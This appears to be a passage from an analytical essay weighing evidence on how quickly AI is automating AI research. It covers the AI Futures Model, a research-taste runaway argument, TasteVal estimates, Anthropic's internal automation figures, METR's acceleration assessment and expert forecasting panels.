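In December 2025, Kokotajlo and three colleagues turned this kind of reasoning into a mathematical simulation called the AI Futures Model. In it, the speed of progress after AI has automated programming depends heavily on how quickly research taste improves as models become more capable.

### Could taste improve itself?

Kokotajlo has argued that taste could even produce runaway progress by itself. The argument goes like this:

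1. The very best researchers seem to have perhaps ten times as much taste as those at the 90th percentile.
2. Their brains are about the same size and they have had about the same amount of experience, so small differences in a mind can make a large difference to taste.
3. Minds that differ from ours by more than we differ from each other could therefore have much better taste than any person.
4. An AI with better taste makes faster progress in AI research, including research on how to improve taste.
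5. If each doubling of taste takes less time than the one before, taste will improve faster and faster.

For example, if the first doubling takes 12 months and each later one takes three quarters as long as the last, the next two take 9 months and about 7. Any number of doublings would fit within 12/(1 − 0.75) = 48 months. In reality something would stop the process, but taste could improve enormously first. If each doubling instead takes a quarter longer than the last, the second takes 15 months and the third nearly 19, so there is no runaway.

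The first three steps make it plausible that AI could have far better taste than people do, although part of the apparent gap between the best researchers and the rest may come from luck, bigger budgets or better colleagues. The fifth step needs different evidence. Even if AI could become far better than people, the second doubling could be harder than the first, and good ideas may become harder to find faster than taste improves.

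P-Zero Research used its results from *TasteVal* to estimate the missing number. It measured how much a model's taste rises with its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's general measure of ability, and put the answer into the AI Futures Model in place of the value that Kokotajlo's own settings imply:

| | Kokotajlo's settings | With *TasteVal*'s estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in the index that doubles taste | about 8 points | 4.6 points |
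| Simulations in which taste alone causes a runaway | 51% | 88% |
| Median date for superintelligence | 2030.5 | 2028.9 |
| Chance of superintelligence before 2030 | 46% | 69% |

P-Zero accurately describes these results as "naive extrapolations, not forecasts". It had to assume that the trend since December 2025 will continue, that taste improves as fast in a huge laboratory as on single-chip tasks, and that models are getting better at choosing problems as quickly as they are at designing experiments. *TasteVal* doesn't test the choice of problems, so there is very little evidence for the last assumption.

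The estimate of 4.6 points is also imprecise. Its 95% interval, 3.1 to 8.8, includes Kokotajlo's value of about 8, so the data don't show that he was wrong. The fast trend appears only in how quickly models reach a good solution, not in how good their final solutions are.

P-Zero also tried a model, by the economist Tom Cunningham and colleagues, of when AI could keep speeding up its own improvement. In that model, this requires research effort to grow by about 17% with each extra point on the capabilities index. Cunningham and colleagues had estimated growth of about 9%, without counting taste. According to *TasteVal*, better taste makes each experiment worth about 16% more per point. In a laboratory that AI runs entirely, this would be enough for self-sustaining progress under most of the assumptions that Cunningham and colleagues consider plausible. If a third of research spending still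 goes to human researchers, it is enough only under the more favourable half of those assumptions, and under none of them if experiments account for more than about 30% of spending.

Even so, P-Zero's method is a better way to correct a forecast than pointing to old mistakes. Before *TasteVal*, the numbers for research taste in such models came from experts' judgement. If those experts are too cautious, a measurement can show by how much, unlike a list of failed predictions about language models.

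### How far had automation gone by late 2026?

Anthropic published an estimate of its own progress in September 2026, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, the company sampled about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude investigated how people did each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude rated how far AI had automated it. The scale runs from 0, where AI does nothing, to 5, where it works entirely alone. At level 4, AI "leads", doing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

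By this measure, Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Claude at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work, but did none of it fully autonomously.

These figures come from Anthropic's model rating its own work. The average could also hide the most important decisions, since choosing what the company should study next may be a tiny share of the tasks. If the 26% of work that Claude led took no human time and the rest went no faster than before, people would get only 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as much done. Any larger gain has to come from the work that people and Claude do together.

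The speed of the change matters more than its level. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes Benjamin Todd's extrapolation that Claude will lead Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and that automation will be nearly complete by the end of that year. But the rest of the work may well be harder to automate than the first quarter was, and extending a steep curve misled forecasters about SWE-bench Verified in 2025.

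OpenAI uses a different standard. In September it said it had built what it calls an automated research intern, a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Such an intern needs little taste, because someone else has chosen the problem. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

Counts of code are a poor guide to how much faster research has become. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and says this almost certainly overstates the real gain. According to a comment on an analysis by Thomas Kwa, if half of an engineer's work isn't coding and every project needs the same mix of coding and other work, even instant coding could at most double the number of finished projects. Under those assumptions,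 most of an eightfold increase in code must be code that people wouldn't otherwise have bothered to write.

### What METR found at Anthropic

The best outside evidence comes from METR, whose staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic between August and October. They saw internal data on unreleased models and interviewed about 15 employees. Their main finding, summarised in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), was that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

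The estimate depends on how the analysis is done. Anthropic's own version of the capabilities index gives 1.9, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Adding other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4, perhaps because the index understated how good Anthropic's earlier models were. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in computing power didn't explain it.

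Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic removed it on the grounds that it could help competitors. According to Globaia's summary of the assessment, the speed-up came mainly from AI helping researchers. AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, although researchers saw "signs of life".

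Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out what a doubling would imply. Cotra works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment. The calculation has three steps:

1. Models improve through better methods and more computing power. If only the methods improve faster, they have to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty.
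2. Finding better methods takes both labour and experiments. If the two are equally important, the speed of discovery rises with the square root of labour. Going 2 to 3 times as fast therefore takes 4 to 9 times as much labour.
3. Faster discovery uses up the easy ideas sooner. To keep up the new pace after several months, AI might have to make researchers about ten times as productive.

Anthropic's staff have informally reported a gain of about 12 times, which fits. But METR's first programming trial showed that people are bad at judging how much AI helps them. In a May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) criticised the company's staff survey for faults including its small sample and the framing of its questions.

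Cotra's calculation treats AI as extra labour, but taste would change the result. If AI helped researchers choose experiments worth twice as much on average, tripling the speed of discovery in the second step would take 4.5 times as much labour instead of 9. So even if METR's estimate is right, we can't tell how much of the acceleration came from AI working faster and how much from better choices of experiments.

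METR's result suggests that recent forecasts about research automation itself were also too low, which makes it more relevant here than LeCun's remarks about tables. Mowshowitz writes that METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, and that the AI-safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

The size of the miss depends on which estimate we use. If the pace of progress doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI made progress about 1.8 times as fast, well above Greenblatt's range. If the pace rose to only 1.4 times its earlier level and AI caused 80% of that increase, AI made progress about 1.3 times as fast, and Greenblatt was roughly right. METR also measured progress on tasks with clear answers, where forecasters since 2020 have most often underestimated progress.

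Some researchers doubt that this kind of speed-up leads to full automation. *Does AI speed up research?*, an online essay, compares research to picking apples. Robots pick them more cheaply than people do but reach only the low branches. In March 2026, agents could find improvements to advanced algorithms that would have taken a professional about a week. But running the agent twice didn't produce two weeks' worth of improvements, because it soon ran out of improvements it could find. The essay concludes that AI lacks the taste to find groundbreaking ideas.

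The comparison explains why a large early speed-up might fade, but it doesn't show how quickly the robot is growing. The models of late 2026 are considerably stronger than those of March. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration over the next year.

### When do researchers expect it?

The LEAP panel's long-range forecasts imply much slower progress than the companies' plans. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked the panel about artificial general intelligence, defined as a commercial system that does better than nine out of ten professionals at almost all the useful tasks in every desk job, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming this happens,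 the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039.

Multiplying the medians gives a rough estimate of about a 20% chance by 2039 and 40% by 2050. With Kokotajlo's settings, the AI Futures Model gives a 50% chance of superintelligence, a much more powerful system, by mid-2030.

The definitions explain some of this difference. An AI system could automate AI research and still be worse at law than most lawyers, and most of a panel may take years to agree. The panel also answered before the autumn's mathematical proofs and METR's assessment of Anthropic.

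The panellists have changed their minds only a little. The institute asked them twice, about nine months apart, how important AI would be by 2040. On its scale, 7 means a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and 8 means a technology of the century, such as electricity. Among the people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' rose from 7.50 to 7.89.

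The panel's reasons for choosing 2050 determine how far its past misses should move that date. If the panellists expect 24 more years of steady improvement, and AI is improving twice as fast as they assume, the work would take 12 years and the date would move to 2038. But if they expect progress to depend on a missing idea, such as a way for models to learn continually, their past errors about the speed of improvement on benchmarks are much weaker evidence of when somebody will have that idea.

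The people who were right about scale disagree about this too. Ilya Sutskever told Patel in November 2025 that 2020 to 2025 had been an age of scaling and that the field was returning to an age of research. He didn't believe that making everything 100 times larger would transform what AI could do, and he guessed that a system that learns as well as a person was 5 to 20 years away. OpenAI, which he co-founded and left in 2024, hopes to have its automated researcher in a little over a year.

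Each side has an interest in its own answer. Sutskever now runs a company with far less computing power than OpenAI or Anthropic, so its success depends more on new ideas, while the larger companies have committed enormous sums to chips. Later tests could also measure part of their disagreement. P-Zero found no invented component in any of the 540 model solutions it labelled. If later tests continue to find almost none, progress could still be very fast on Anthropic's account, in which research is mostly scaling and repair, but it should slow down on Sutskever's.
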